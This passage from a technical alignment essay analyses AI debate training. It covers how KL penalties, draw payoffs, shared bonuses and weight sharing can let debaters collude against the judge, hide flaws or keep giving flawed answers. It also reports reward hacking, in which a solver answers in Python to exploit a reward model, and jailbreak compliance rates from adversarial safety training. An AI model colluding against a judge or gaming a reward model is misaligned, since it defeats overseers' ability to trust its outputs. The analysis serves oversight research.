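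A model can recover from a bad starting point if the reward can move it away from there. Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to give wrong answers, and after debate training her accuracy still reached a peak similar to that in the usual runs. A strong KL penalty towards the misprompted model would have worked against that recovery.

### When the judge is wrong

Developers accept this bias toward the reference model because they don't fully trust the judge. Munos and colleagues motivate the penalty by pointing out that a preference model may be most accurate on responses like the reference model's, since the reference model may have produced the preference model's training data. A developer may also want to stay near a model known to be safe.

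In the earlier version of the checking game where the judge can't follow technical flaws, unpenalized training leads Alice to give flawed answers every time. With the original reference and τ = 0.1, 41% of her answers are flawed at equilibrium, compared with 30% under the reference itself. At τ = 0.01, the share rises to 94%. A strong penalty therefore limits both the damage from a bad judge and what debate can achieve with a good one. The right τ depends on how much the developer trusts the judge's verdicts on unfamiliar arguments.

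*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this protective effect in language models. It compared self-play with and without a penalty for leaving the reference model. The models competed to write the response that a judge model preferred, and the judge could be as small as 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses and corrects for length, the penalty raised the win rate from 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B and from 38.8% to 43.7% for LLaMA-8B, but only from 50.5% to 51.8% for Gemma-2B. These gains came after tuning the penalty. The models also didn't criticise each other, so the experiment is better evidence about over-optimising against a flawed judge than about debate.

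Tang and colleagues also found that the direction of the divergence matters. The penalty above is the "reverse" KL, which averages over the trained model's outputs. The "forward" KL averages over the reference's outputs, so it mainly penalizes a model for dropping the reference's habits. Strengthening the forward version shortened responses, while strengthening the reverse version raised the win rate before the correction for length. Combining the two worked best for Mistral-7B. The forward version might therefore partly replace a length penalty when debaters face a judge with a verbosity bias. In a one-shot game it would also be separable, because it too depends only on the debater's own policy.

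KL penalties can also discourage nonsense. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), Kuba, Gu and colleagues say their penalty stopped a model that writes difficult questions from producing meaningless adversarial text, although some of their runs still degenerated.

### Play that settles down

Unpenalized play can cycle even when its average converges. The KL penalty can make current play converge as well. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. At each step, a player chooses the policy that maximises

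expected reward − τ KL(policy‖reference) − (1/η) KL(policy‖current policy).

The first KL term acts as a magnet that pulls play towards the reference. The second limits how far the policy moves in one step, with step size η. If both players update this way in a one-shot zero-sum game, their divergence from the saddle point falls by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per step, provided η is at most τ/L², where L bounds the size of the payoffs. Sokota and colleagues note that the magnet is essential, because without it a simple gradient version of the algorithm cycles or diverges at any step size.

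The convergence guarantee becomes much weaker as the penalty τ falls. In the checking game, all of Alice's rewards lie within 0.375 of their midpoint, so we can subtract the midpoint and use L = 0.375. With the largest permitted step, the divergence is guaranteed to halve within about 10 steps at τ = 0.1, but only within about 1,000 steps at τ = 0.01.

Munos and colleagues prove a similar result for Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the model trains against a blend of itself and the reference. After T steps, its divergence from equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), a bound that again grows as 1/τ² when τ shrinks. In a summarisation experiment judged by a large language model, the best version won 59% of comparisons against ordinary self-play. Munos and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and did not tune the methods carefully.

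These proofs assume that rewards are exact and that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, but neither is true for a neural network. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that current play converges under general policy parameterisations, which is closer to practice. However, its analysis of plain self-play may require a high minimum level of regularisation, because each player's best reply keeps changing as the opponent learns.

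Debate training might also stabilize without a KL penalty. Kenton and colleagues matched checkpoints against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. They found that win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training and saw no clear cycles. But they describe their training algorithm only as proprietary, so we can't tell from this result whether a KL penalty is needed.

### Moving the reference

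A developer can keep the stability and remove most of the lean by updating the reference. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) solve the penalized game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. In the checking game with τ fixed at 0.1, Alice gives flawed answers 17.3% of the time in the first solution, 5.8% in the second and 1.5% in the third. Perolat and colleagues prove that the sequence reaches an equilibrium of the original game if all of that game's equilibria use every strategy. The checking game doesn't meet this condition, because Alice never gives flawed answers at equilibrium, but they conjecture that the result extends to such cases. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* uses a related scheme to remove the need for a minimum penalty.

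Each update to the reference model also loosens the tie to the original model. With the judge who can't follow technical flaws, the same three rounds raise the share of flawed answers to 41%, then 53%, then 64%. Updating the reference therefore makes sense only when the developer trusts the judge, because otherwise it slowly undoes the penalty's protection.

### When one debater affects the other's penalty

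In most debates, Bob reads Alice's answer before he writes, so his penalty depends on how differently he and the reference model would respond to that answer. Over a longer debate, each debater's expected penalty is the sum of the divergences at all of its turns, averaged over the transcripts the two produce together. Each penalty therefore depends on both debaters' policies.

Suppose the reference model, playing Bob, concedes 80% of the time when Alice's answer is sound and 40% of the time when it is flawed, while the trained Bob always objects. Kenton and colleagues saw a shift in this direction, from frequent concessions early in training to very few later. The trained Bob's divergence from the reference is log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, after a sound answer and log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, after a flawed one. At τ = 0.1, Alice's choice of answer therefore changes his penalty by 0.11. This difference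 is the interaction part of the summed reward, measured from a baseline where Alice's answer is sound and Bob behaves like the reference.

The same dependence appears in adversarial safety training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to write attacks and to respond to them, with a KL penalty on every token. The attacker chooses the prompt, so it influences how far the defender must depart from the reference to answer well. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, but their proof is for a zero-sum game without the penalty. With the penalty, the defender would keep some probability of every response that the reference might give, including unsafe ones.

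We can bound how much room this leaves for collusion. Alice writes her opening answer before Bob has written anything, so the penalty on it depends only on her own policy and drops out. Let D be the total divergence that both debaters build up after that opening, averaged over debates in which we pick a checkpoint of Alice's and a checkpoint of Bob's independently. The verdict contributes 1 to the joint reward however the checkpoints are paired, and divergence can't be negative, so correlation can at most save the debaters the whole of this penalty:

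correlation gain ≤ τD.

Independently chosen checkpoints therefore form a Nash equilibrium to within 2ε + τD. If D is 20 nats, the second term is 0.02 at τ = 0.001, but 0.2 at τ = 0.01, where the bound guarantees little. The true correlation gain may be much smaller.

In the objection game, suppose the reference model is bad at attacking and defending at once, so each debater needs k extra nats of divergence when both object and none otherwise. The KL penalty then subtracts an extra τk from each debater's reward when both object, which allows exact collusive equilibria once τk exceeds 0.3. This requires k to be more than 3 nats at τ = 0.1 and more than 30 at τ = 0.01.

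### Crediting the opponent's penalty

Perolat and colleagues give a way to restore the constant sum. Whenever a debater writes a turn y after a transcript h, the developer subtracts

τ log(π(y | h)/μ(y | h))

from that debater's reward and adds the same amount to the opponent's. Here π is the writer's policy and μ its reference. The two rewards add to 1 after every debate, whatever transcript results. Munos and colleagues' game includes the same credit, but in a one-shot game it makes no difference to either player's incentives. In a debate with several turns it does, because each debater can now influence the amount it receives.

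For two-player zero-sum games with many turns, Perolat and colleagues prove that the credited game has a unique equilibrium and that an idealised learner converges to it exponentially fast. The rate depends on the probability that the opponent's play leads to the least likely situation. That probability can be reasonably large in a poker game with a few hundred situations, but it is tiny in a debate, where any sentence can follow any other. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about how long training would take.

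Perolat and colleagues describe a second method, which divides each turn's penalty by the probability that the opponent's moves would lead to that transcript. This exactly cancels the opponent's influence on the expected penalty, so the penalties become separable again without any credit. But if Alice would write a particular answer once in a million debates, the method multiplies the penalty for Bob's reply by a million. Perolat and colleagues consider the credit better suited to methods that learn from samples.

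The credit has its own drawback, because it rewards each debater for pushing the other away from the reference. Suppose Bob can tell whether Alice's answer is flawed before he decides whether to check it, and suppose again that Alice's reference gives flawed answers 30% of the time and Bob's reference checks 5% of the time. At τ = 0.1, Bob checks about 99% of flawed answers. Alice earns about 0.21 for a flawed answer without the credit and about 0.50 with it, because Bob had to depart so far from his reference to catch her. The credit raises her equilibrium share of flawed answers from 0.04% to 0.8%.

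The debaters could not collude in this game, since Bob's best response to a flawed answer doesn't depend on how often Alice gives one. The credit therefore only moves the minimax strategy away from honesty. It is more useful when both debaters can save on penalties by holding back, as in the objection game. A smaller τ reduces the shift away from honesty in either case. At τ = 0.01, the credit adds only 0.03 to what Alice earns for a flaw that Bob catches, and she gives almost no flawed answers with or without it.

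## Draws, joint penalties and other auxiliary rewards

Besides rewarding debaters for winning, brevity or staying close to a reference model, developers may deduct points for output that a program can't parse, penalize both debaters when the judge can't decide, or give a bonus for matching an answer key. Whether such a reward makes collusion possible again depends mostly on what it measures. A reward is usually separable if it scores one debater's own output, but usually not if it scores how the debate ends. A reward that scores debaters against an outside standard may or may not be separable.

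### Format rewards

Liu and colleagues use format rewards in their game between an attacker and a defender. Each player gains a fixed amount if its output divides properly into private reasoning and a public answer, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. The attacker rewrites a harmful or benign seed prompt, and earns a further reward if the rewrite keeps the seed's intent. Because the attacker writes first, its format and intent rewards depend only on its own strategy and are separable.

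The defender's format reward can depend on both players, because the defender reads the prompt before it writes. For example, a prompt that provokes very long reasoning might make the defender hit its limit of 2,048 tokens before it reaches an answer. Let F be the size of the format reward, so that a failure costs the defender 2F. Let φ be the share of games in which the defender fails when we pair attacker and defender checkpoints independently. The two players' rewards for the outcome cancel, and correlation can at most prevent every failure, so

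correlation gain ≤ 2Fφ.

If F is 1 and the defender fails in 0.5% of games, the gain is at most 0.01.

Kenton and colleagues enforce their format differently, by replacing a debater's whole reward with −1 if it doesn't produce a valid reasoning trace. In the checking game, suppose Bob checks Alice's answer but breaks the format, and Alice keeps her own reward. Bob's reward falls by 1.1 (from 0.1 to −1) if her answer is sound and by 1.8 (from 0.8 to −1) if it is flawed. The penalty therefore has an interaction part of −0.7, which a fixed deduction would not have. The interaction matters little if format failures are rare, since each one lowers the debater's reward by at most 2 and the bound above applies with F = 1.

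Format rules can also do harm without collusion. In a separate experiment with no critic, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to write numbered steps of limited length and penalized violations. Her accuracy peaked lower than without the rule and then fell faster. They speculate that keeping to the format took capacity away from mathematical reasoning.

### Shaping rewards as constraints

Liu and colleagues write that their format and intent rewards would break the zero-sum structure if they were part of the payoff. They therefore treat these rewards as soft versions of rules about what each player may do. On this reading, the players compete only over a core payoff, which covers harmful responses and wrong refusals. As the weight on the rules goes to infinity, the game becomes exactly zero-sum between players who obey them.

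The weight doesn't need to be large to rule out collusion. The collapse holds at any weight when the terms are separable, so the players can't profit from correlating their play even if they often break the rules. The weight does matter for Liu and colleagues' theorem that the defender is safe against every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, because the theorem covers only the core payoff. In that payoff, the defender earns −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal.

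The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the defender responds unsafely to some prompt x. An attacker who always sent x would hold the defender's reward to −1, so the defender must average −1 at equilibrium. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

With shaping rewards, the attacker may lose some amount c by sending x. If the defender's average core payoff at equilibrium is V, the attacker gains 1 + V in core payoff by switching to x and loses c in shaping reward, so it has no reason to switch if c is at least 1 + V. If refusals meet the format, the defender can still secure a V of at least 0 by refusing everything. Unsafe responses can therefore remain at equilibrium, but only to prompts that lose the attacker at least 1 in shaping reward.

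A heavier weight increases the penalty for breaking the rules, so the theorem covers fewer of the prompts that break them. In the limit, it covers only the prompts that the rules allow, but people who attack a deployed model don't have to follow the rules. The limiting version also needs a small repair. Its rules require the attacker to stay able to write benign prompts and forbid the defender to refuse benign requests, but the proof uses an attacker who always sends one prompt and a defender who always refuses. The argument still works if each player changes its behaviour only for a single harmful seed.

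In practice, players may break the rules and accept the penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of its prompts that kept the seed's intent fell to about 60%. In self-play, the defender avoided harmful responses in nearly 100% of training games. Yet the largest model (14 billion parameters) still complied with 37% of the adversarial harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark, down from 74% before training. The attacker would have gained by finding prompts like these, so the gap between the training and benchmark results looks like incomplete learning rather than collusion.

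### When the judge cannot decide

A penalty for an inconclusive debate depends on what both debaters say. In an example from the 2020 post that calls the zero-sum assumption critical, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but the post argues that doing so becomes counterproductive if confusion means that both debaters lose.

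To check this, suppose the debater would win half the time by staying silent, and the extra 5 percentage points apply whenever the judge isn't confused. If a draw is worth half a win, pointing out the flaw earns

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545,

which is better than 0.5. If both lose when the judge is confused, it earns only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495.

With the joint penalty, a debater who would win with probability w by staying silent should speak up only if w is below 0.45. With draws worth half a win, the threshold is 0.95. Under a joint penalty, a debater who is ahead or level therefore does better by staying silent, while one who expects to lose still has a reason to speak.

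In this example, the debater withholds the flaw for its own benefit, whether or not the opponent cooperates. The penalty has changed which strategy is best, so this isn't yet collusion. But the same penalty can also make collusion profitable. Let each debater receive k when the debate is inconclusive, and let them split a reward of 1 otherwise. If D(a, b) is the probability of an inconclusive debate, then the sum of their rewards is

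1 − (1 − 2k) D(a, b).

This is constant when k is one half. For any other k, the interaction part of D carries over into the sum.

In the toy game where both answers are flawed, suppose the judge can't decide when both debaters expose a flaw or both stay silent. The rewards, with Alice's first, become:

| | Bob exposes | Bob stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice exposes | k, k | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Alice stays silent | 0.2, 0.8 | k, k |

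If k is between 0.2 and 0.8, exposing is better whatever the other debater does. Below 0.2, each debater does better by doing the opposite of the other. At k = 0, where both lose an inconclusive debate, they can take turns exposing flaws. Each then averages 0.5, and a debater who switched to always exposing while the other kept taking turns would average 0.4, so taking turns is a CCE. If they chose independently, each would expose 80% of the time at the symmetric equilibrium and earn 0.16, and the judge would hear about both flaws in 64% of debates. When they collude by taking turns, the judge never hears about both flaws, and each debater earns about three times as much.

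If k is above 0.8, a draw is worth more than a win from a lone objection, and both debaters staying silent is an equilibrium. A well-meant bonus can have the same effect. The post warns against rewarding both debaters if both propose a good solution, and in practice the judge has to decide whether they have. If each debater gets a bonus β when the judge hears no objection to either answer, mutual silence gives each of them 0.5 + β. Exposing a flaw while the other stays silent earns only 0.8, so mutual silence becomes an equilibrium once β exceeds 0.3. The correlation gain is zero, so measuring it alone would not reveal the problem. Both debaters exposing flaws is also an equilibrium, and low regret doesn't determine which of the two they reach.

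If draws are rare, rewarding them leaves much more room for collusion than penalizing them. Let k be each debater's payoff for a draw, and let D̄ be the share of debates that end in a draw when the debaters draw their strategies independently from their marginals. If k is below one half, correlation can increase the debaters' total payoff only by eliminating draws, so the gain is at most (1 − 2k)D̄. If k is above one half, correlation could turn every other debate into a draw, so the gain is at most (2k − 1)(1 − D̄). With a 3% draw rate, the maximum gain is 0.03 if a draw counts as a loss for both debaters (k = 0) and 0.97 if it counts as a win for both (k = 1).

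As with the joint penalty for objections, debaters with small regrets can still play badly even where exposing is the better choice, so it is safest to keep k close to one half. Each debater's regret is only 0.01 per debate for taking turns at k = 0.22 and for permanent silence at k = 0.79.

Kenton and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with debates that permitted draws, and others with a frozen critic. They report in a single sentence that performance was similar to or worse than training without a critic. They conclude that Bob must train alongside Alice, which would explain the frozen-critic result but not the result for draws. They give neither figures nor the payoff for a draw, so we can't tell whether the debaters colluded, Bob settled for draws because they were easier than finding flaws, or the judge gave less informative verdicts.

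### Bonuses for the truth

An answer key lets a developer reward correctness directly. Suppose Alice gets a bonus whenever her opening answer matches the key. Because she answers before Bob writes anything, the bonus is separable, and it moves the minimax strategy towards honesty. In the version of the checking game where the judge can't follow technical flaws, a flawed answer earns Alice at most 0.05 more than a sound one, so a bonus above 0.05 for sound answers makes them the better choice for her whatever Bob does.

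The developer needs labels for only some of the questions. If Alice can't tell which questions are labelled, a bonus of 0.6 on a tenth of them averages 0.06 per question, which is enough here. Kenton and colleagues used no labels in their main debate runs because they wanted to model tasks where labels don't exist. This bonus is most useful when some tasks have labels and others don't, provided that Alice doesn't learn to recognise the labelled ones.

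A developer could instead reward both debaters when the judge reaches the correct verdict. If each receives β times the share of votes for the correct verdict, the sum of their rewards is

1 + 2β × (accuracy of the verdict).

A shared reward for judge accuracy usually has an interaction part, because accuracy depends on the combination of both sides' arguments. But the debaters can raise their joint reward only by making the judge more accurate, so any gain from correlating their strategies is a gain in accuracy, and they gain nothing by colluding against the judge.

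The debate stays adversarial as long as β is below 1. If Alice's answer is correct and she gets a share r of the votes, Bob earns 1 − r from the verdict and βr from the bonus, or 1 − (1 − β)r in total, so he still does better when r is low. At β = 1 he earns the same whether or not the judge accepts a correct answer, and above 1 he earns more if the judge accepts it. In the example with technical flaws, a β of 0.06 is enough to make sound answers best for Alice. But as Sornwanee's game showed, a small bonus of this kind doesn't guarantee honest equilibria.

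A shared reward also does not ensure that either debater will expose flaws. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, model debaters who all benefit from agreeing on the truth but individually lose something when they change their minds. Each therefore has an incentive to leave exploring other views to someone else. Something similar could happen if a developer replaced the contest for the verdict with a shared reward. Suppose both debaters gain 0.75 if a flaw is exposed, but a debater who exposes it loses 0.15. In the symmetric equilibrium where they choose independently, each stays silent 20% of the time, so the flaw goes unexposed in 4% of cases. In ordinary debate, the debater who exposes a flaw gains and the other loses, so neither can benefit by leaving it to the opponent.

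A bonus for correct verdicts may also be hard to learn from. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob against a frozen Alice and rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict, which sometimes meant defending her answer. His reward rose slowly, and they suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too unlikely to change its initial view. Collusion can't explain the slow progress, because only Bob was learning.

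Rewards for correctness and for persuading a checker can also compete within one model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, discuss models that learn to write solutions a weaker verifier can check. These models are less accurate than models trained only to be correct, a loss known as the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee propose training one model to solve the problem and another to translate its solution into a form that is easy to check. A debate developer could similarly let one model choose the answer and another defend it, so that pressure to persuade the judge doesn't affect the choice of answer.

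All these results assume ground-truth labels. If a model's estimate of the truth replaces these labels, the joint reward rises with the estimate rather than with accuracy, and both debaters can gain by misleading the model.

### Quality scores in Language Self-Play

Kuba and colleagues developed Language Self-Play, which adds a quality score to a zero-sum game. One model plays both a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which responds to them. In the zero-sum version, the Solver receives a reward model's score for its response, and the Challenger receives minus the average score over several responses. The Challenger therefore learns to write instructions that the Solver handles badly.

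With one reward model, the Solver often learned to answer most queries in Python, even when that clearly wasn't helpful. The Solver was exploiting the reward model, which overrated these responses. This was reward hacking but not collusion, because the responses lowered the Challenger's reward by as much as they raised the Solver's.

Kuba and colleagues responded by adding a quality score, in which the original model awards up to seven points. The Solver receives the score for each response and the Challenger receives the average, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Two points depend only on the instruction and reward a clear task and a clear, specific and well-structured request. These points are separable because the Challenger writes the instruction before the Solver responds. The other five are for qualities of the response, such as answering the core of the question and having a style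 the user would like. They depend on both players, since some instructions are easier to answer well than others.

Both players now benefit from instructions that lead to tidy, likeable responses. Adding the quality score to the Solver's reward and subtracting it from the Challenger's would have kept the game zero-sum. But the Challenger would then have gained by writing instructions that nobody could answer well, which the score was meant to prevent.

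Kuba and colleagues tested both versions on a small Llama model by comparing its responses with those of the untrained model on AlpacaEval. (The untrained model would win a third of comparisons against itself, because ties count separately.) The overall win rates were:

| Starting point | Before self-play | Zero-sum | With quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
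| Model already trained with reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

The quality score made little difference with the first starting model but more with the second. On Vicuna, a set of open-ended conversational questions, the second model's win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% with the quality score and to 36.3% with the zero-sum version. These runs used a different reward model, which Kuba and colleagues found much more reliable than the one used when the Python responses appeared, so we can't attribute the improvement to fixing that problem.

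The version with the quality score also did worse on some tasks, including Koala, a set of typical chatbot queries. Kuba and colleagues think this is because training favoured structured, orderly instructions. We would expect this if both players gained from such instructions, but the two points for the instruction alone would also push the Challenger towards them. The experiment also has no judge whose verdict depends on one player exposing the other's mistakes. It shows that a non-zero-sum term can improve training, but not that such a term would be safe in debate.

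### Prover–estimator debate

A debate can have the right reward sum and still have problems in training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

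The protocol is meant to stop Alice from hiding an error among subclaims that are too hard to check. In earlier recursive debates, Bob could lose because he couldn't find the error, even if he knew there was one. Here he can express his doubt by assigning low probabilities, and Alice must show where they are wrong. If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins.

A verifier gives Alice a payoff V between −1 and 1 and gives Bob −V, so the game is zero-sum and its sum passes the test without adjustment. The paper's theorem is about whether honest play wins. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. If Alice can commit to a mixed strategy in a zero-sum game, her best choice is a minimax strategy, so low regret leads her to the same kind of play. Bob's strategy is less secure, because his best reply to one of Alice's strategies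 may do badly against another.

Alice can win with a correct argument only if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. If all her arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by basing stability on the subclaims' marginal probabilities instead of their conditional ones. The change affects which true claims Alice can defend, but the rewards still add to zero.

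In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with this protocol, using separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models acted as an oracle, labelling subclaims true or false. Guan and Hou report that the agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, and attribute this to a mismatch between what the game rewards at equilibrium and what gradient-based training learns.

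But the rewards they used were not those of the zero-sum game. The estimator's penalty for a subclaim was (y − p)², where p is its stated probability and y is 1 if the oracle says the subclaim is true and 0 otherwise. The prover was rewarded for choosing subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for decompositions that led to correct final answers, and it had a KL penalty. These rewards don't sum to zero, and they can give the two players a common interest. If the estimator gives a probability of 0.5 to a subclaim it can't assess, it loses 0.25. If it gives 0.99 to an obviously true one, it loses only 0.0001. Both players could therefore do well if the prover wrote trivial subclaims, as long as its reward for correct answers outweighed what it earned from the estimator's mistakes.

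Exploiting the estimator's weaknesses isn't collusion, since the prover gained from the estimator's errors. The uninformative play could be collusion of the kind just described, but it seems more likely that the models had learned very little. Guan and Hou trained for at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth one, so the prover got at most 20 updates. They argue that the failure wasn't merely a matter of scale, but a small model with so few updates may still have had high regret.

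In some debates with their untrained baseline, the average penalty appeared to be zero because the estimator hadn't given a valid probability and so received no score. If a training reward also left invalid output unscored, the estimator could avoid every penalty by breaking the format. A fixed deduction for invalid output would prevent this, as long as it was larger than the penalty for an honest but uncertain estimate.

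## When one network plays both debaters

The constant-sum proof treats Alice and Bob as two learners, each able to change its strategy while the other's stays the same. Kenton and colleagues instead trained a single network to play both roles, with a different prompt for each, and Liu and colleagues did the same with their attacker and defender. The game still has a constant sum when the roles share a network, because Alice still gets r and Bob 1 − r. But sharing weakens the premise that each player can deviate alone, because any update to the shared weights can change how both roles play. Separate networks would avoid this, but Kenton and colleagues point out that they would double the memory needed.

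### One policy, two roles

*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies agents of different types that share one network, using a simulated market as the test case. It compares this to two people who each submit a chess program before a coin toss decides who plays white. Each program has to play well from both sides, so the contest is between whole programs. A policy is a "shared equilibrium" if nobody gains by submitting a different one when everyone else uses it.

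We can treat debate the same way. Let the current policy play p as Alice and q as Bob, and let a rival policy play a′ as Alice and b′ as Bob. If a coin toss assigns the roles, the rival's expected reward is

½ [r(a′, q) + 1 − r(p, b′)].

The two policies' rewards add to 1, and a policy that plays a copy of itself always gets ½. Over a training run with marginals p̄ and q̄, the shared policy's average regret is therefore

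½ [max over a′ of r(a′, q̄) − min over b′ of r(p̄, b′)].

The constant-sum proof relies on showing that the difference in brackets is small. If the shared policy's average regret is ε, the difference is 2ε, the same as the bound for two separate learners with average regret ε each. So the collapse still happens with weight sharing, as long as the network can combine any way of playing Alice with any way of playing Bob. Role prompts help because they give the network different inputs in the two roles. The network also needs enough capacity to store two different ways of behaving.

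Even then, training may not reach low regret. Vadori and colleagues prove convergence only for games in which any change of strategy that gains enough against a copy still playing the old strategy also raises some overall measure of skill. Rock-paper-scissors has no such measure, because paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors.

### When the roles cannot move separately

The checking game shows what can happen without enough capacity. If Alice gives flawed answers in a share f of debates and Bob checks a share c, her reward is

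r = 0.9 + f(0.05 − 0.75c).

Raising f changes Alice's reward at a rate of 0.05 − 0.75c, and raising c changes Bob's at a rate of 0.75f. Now suppose the network has only one adjustable number, z, which sets both f and c. It might represent something like boldness, which makes Alice skip steps and makes Bob attack. The combined push on z is

0.05 − 0.75z + 0.75z = 0.05.

This is always positive, so training raises z to 1. Alice then always gives flawed answers and Bob always checks them. She earns 0.2, although sound answers would earn her 0.9. Yet the shared policy has no regret compared with the other policies this network can represent, because none of them gives sound answers while still checking. The debaters aren't colluding, since Bob gains exactly what Alice loses, but a developer who deploys only Alice's answers always gets flawed ones.

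A less extreme network can get stuck in the same place. Suppose each push on one role's behaviour also moves the other's, at a fraction κ of the strength. When f and c are both 1, Alice's own reward pushes her flawed answers down at a rate of 0.70. Bob's reward pushes his checking up at a rate of 0.75, which also pushes Alice's flawed answers up at a rate of 0.75κ. She stays stuck if κ is above about 0.93. Below that, the push from her own reward is stronger, and she starts to give sound answers.

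Kenton and colleagues list interference between the roles as a limitation of their method, but their network did separate them. Alice became more accurate while Bob became more adversarial. In one version of the prompt, Bob was to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and in another he was to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, Bob attacked and nitpicked under both prompts, because the reward determined how the network played the role that the prompt assigned.

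### Which reward trains which words

Training a language model on rewards raises or lowers the probability of the words it wrote, depending on the reward they receive. With one network in both roles, the developer has to decide which reward each debater's words receive. Let s_A and s_B be any added terms, so that Alice's reward is r + s_A and Bob's is 1 − r + s_B. Write ∇_A for the direction in which the weights should move to raise a quantity through Alice's words alone, and ∇_B for the same through Bob's. If each role's words receive that role's reward, the average update is

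∇_A (r + s_A) + ∇_B (−r + s_B).

The update is adversarial because r has opposite signs in the two parts. Vadori and colleagues prove that, on average, this kind of update is equivalent to picking one agent at random and improving its reward while the others keep the current policy. Each update is therefore computed as a unilateral deviation, even though applying it changes both roles.

If all the words receive the total of the two rewards, the update is instead

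(∇_A + ∇_B)(s_A + s_B).

The verdict doesn't affect the total reward, because r and 1 − r add to 1 in every debate. The network therefore learns only to maximize the sum of both debaters' added terms. A developer could make this mistake by reusing single-model training code that treats the whole transcript as one output with one reward.

In the objection game, suppose each debater loses 0.1 when both object. If each role receives its own reward, as it should, objecting still gains a debater 0.3 when the other is silent and 0.2 when the other objects, so both still learn to object. The total reward is 0.8 when both object and 1 otherwise. If all the words mistakenly receive this total, the penalty alone determines what the network learns. It learns to avoid double objections, and if it has a single rate of objecting for both roles, it ends up silent.

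Mixing the rewards has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose each debater receives its own reward plus a fraction ω of its opponent's, and both lose d when both object. Objecting is then the better choice in every case only if

d < 0.3(1 − ω)/(1 + ω).

With ω at one half, the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure keeps the roles' rewards separate. For each question, it picks one turn at random and generates the turns before it once. It samples several responses for the chosen turn and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. Only the words in the chosen turn affect the update. When that turn is Bob's, for example, the procedure compares several critiques of the same solution, so Alice's words never receive credit for Bob's reward.

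### Why shared interests can build up

Even with the right rewards, gradient-based training may handle the debaters' shared interests differently from their conflict. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) analyses players that each adjust their own parameters by gradient steps. It splits the matrix of second derivatives that governs these steps into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. When only the symmetric part is present, the players are in effect improving a single common function and learning converges, whereas their parameters circle when only the antisymmetric part is present.

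For a simple example, let Alice choose a number x and Bob a number y, with rewards

(m + v)xy for Alice and (m − v)xy for Bob.

The rewards sum to 2mxy, so m measures the debaters' shared interest and v their conflict. Under gradient learning, x changes at rate (m + v)y and y at rate (m − v)x. If m is zero, x and y circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) indefinitely. If v is zero and m is positive, x and y reinforce each other and grow steadily.

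When a small shared interest concerns the same behaviour as the conflict, it doesn't stop x and y from cycling, as long as v is larger than m. But suppose the debaters' conflict is over which line of argument to use, while their shared interest is in something else, such as keeping debates short. Let the conflict have strength 1 and the shared interest strength 0.1. The lines of argument return to where they started after about 6.3 units of training time. In that time, a common lean towards short debates grows by a factor of about 1.9. After ten cycles it has grown more than 500-fold, unless it reaches some limit first. A minor added term can therefore have a lasting effect even when the verdict matters much more in any single debate.

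A constant sum doesn't always produce cycles. In the toy game, for example, both debaters move straight to exposing flaws. Balduzzi and colleagues also give a zero-sum game with no antisymmetric part. Cycling comes from the part of the verdict that depends on both players' choices together.

The analysis assumes that each player has its own parameters. If x and y are the same number w, the two pushes on it are (m + v)w and (m − v)w, which sum to 2mw. The conflict term v cancels and only the shared-interest term m remains, even though each role received its own reward. The same cancellation removed the 0.75z terms in the checking game. Overlapping weights can therefore remove the conflict between the debaters from training, just as a mistake in assigning rewards can. Effects that depend on only one player's choice can survive, so a network with a single rate of objecting would still learn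 to object in the toy game.

Cycles also limit how fast the debaters can learn. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that rotation can force developers to use extremely small learning rates. In the example above with m at 0 and v at 1, each finite step lands slightly outside the circle. The distance from the equilibrium grows about 3.4-fold per cycle with a step size of 0.4, but only about 1.4-fold with a step size of 0.1.

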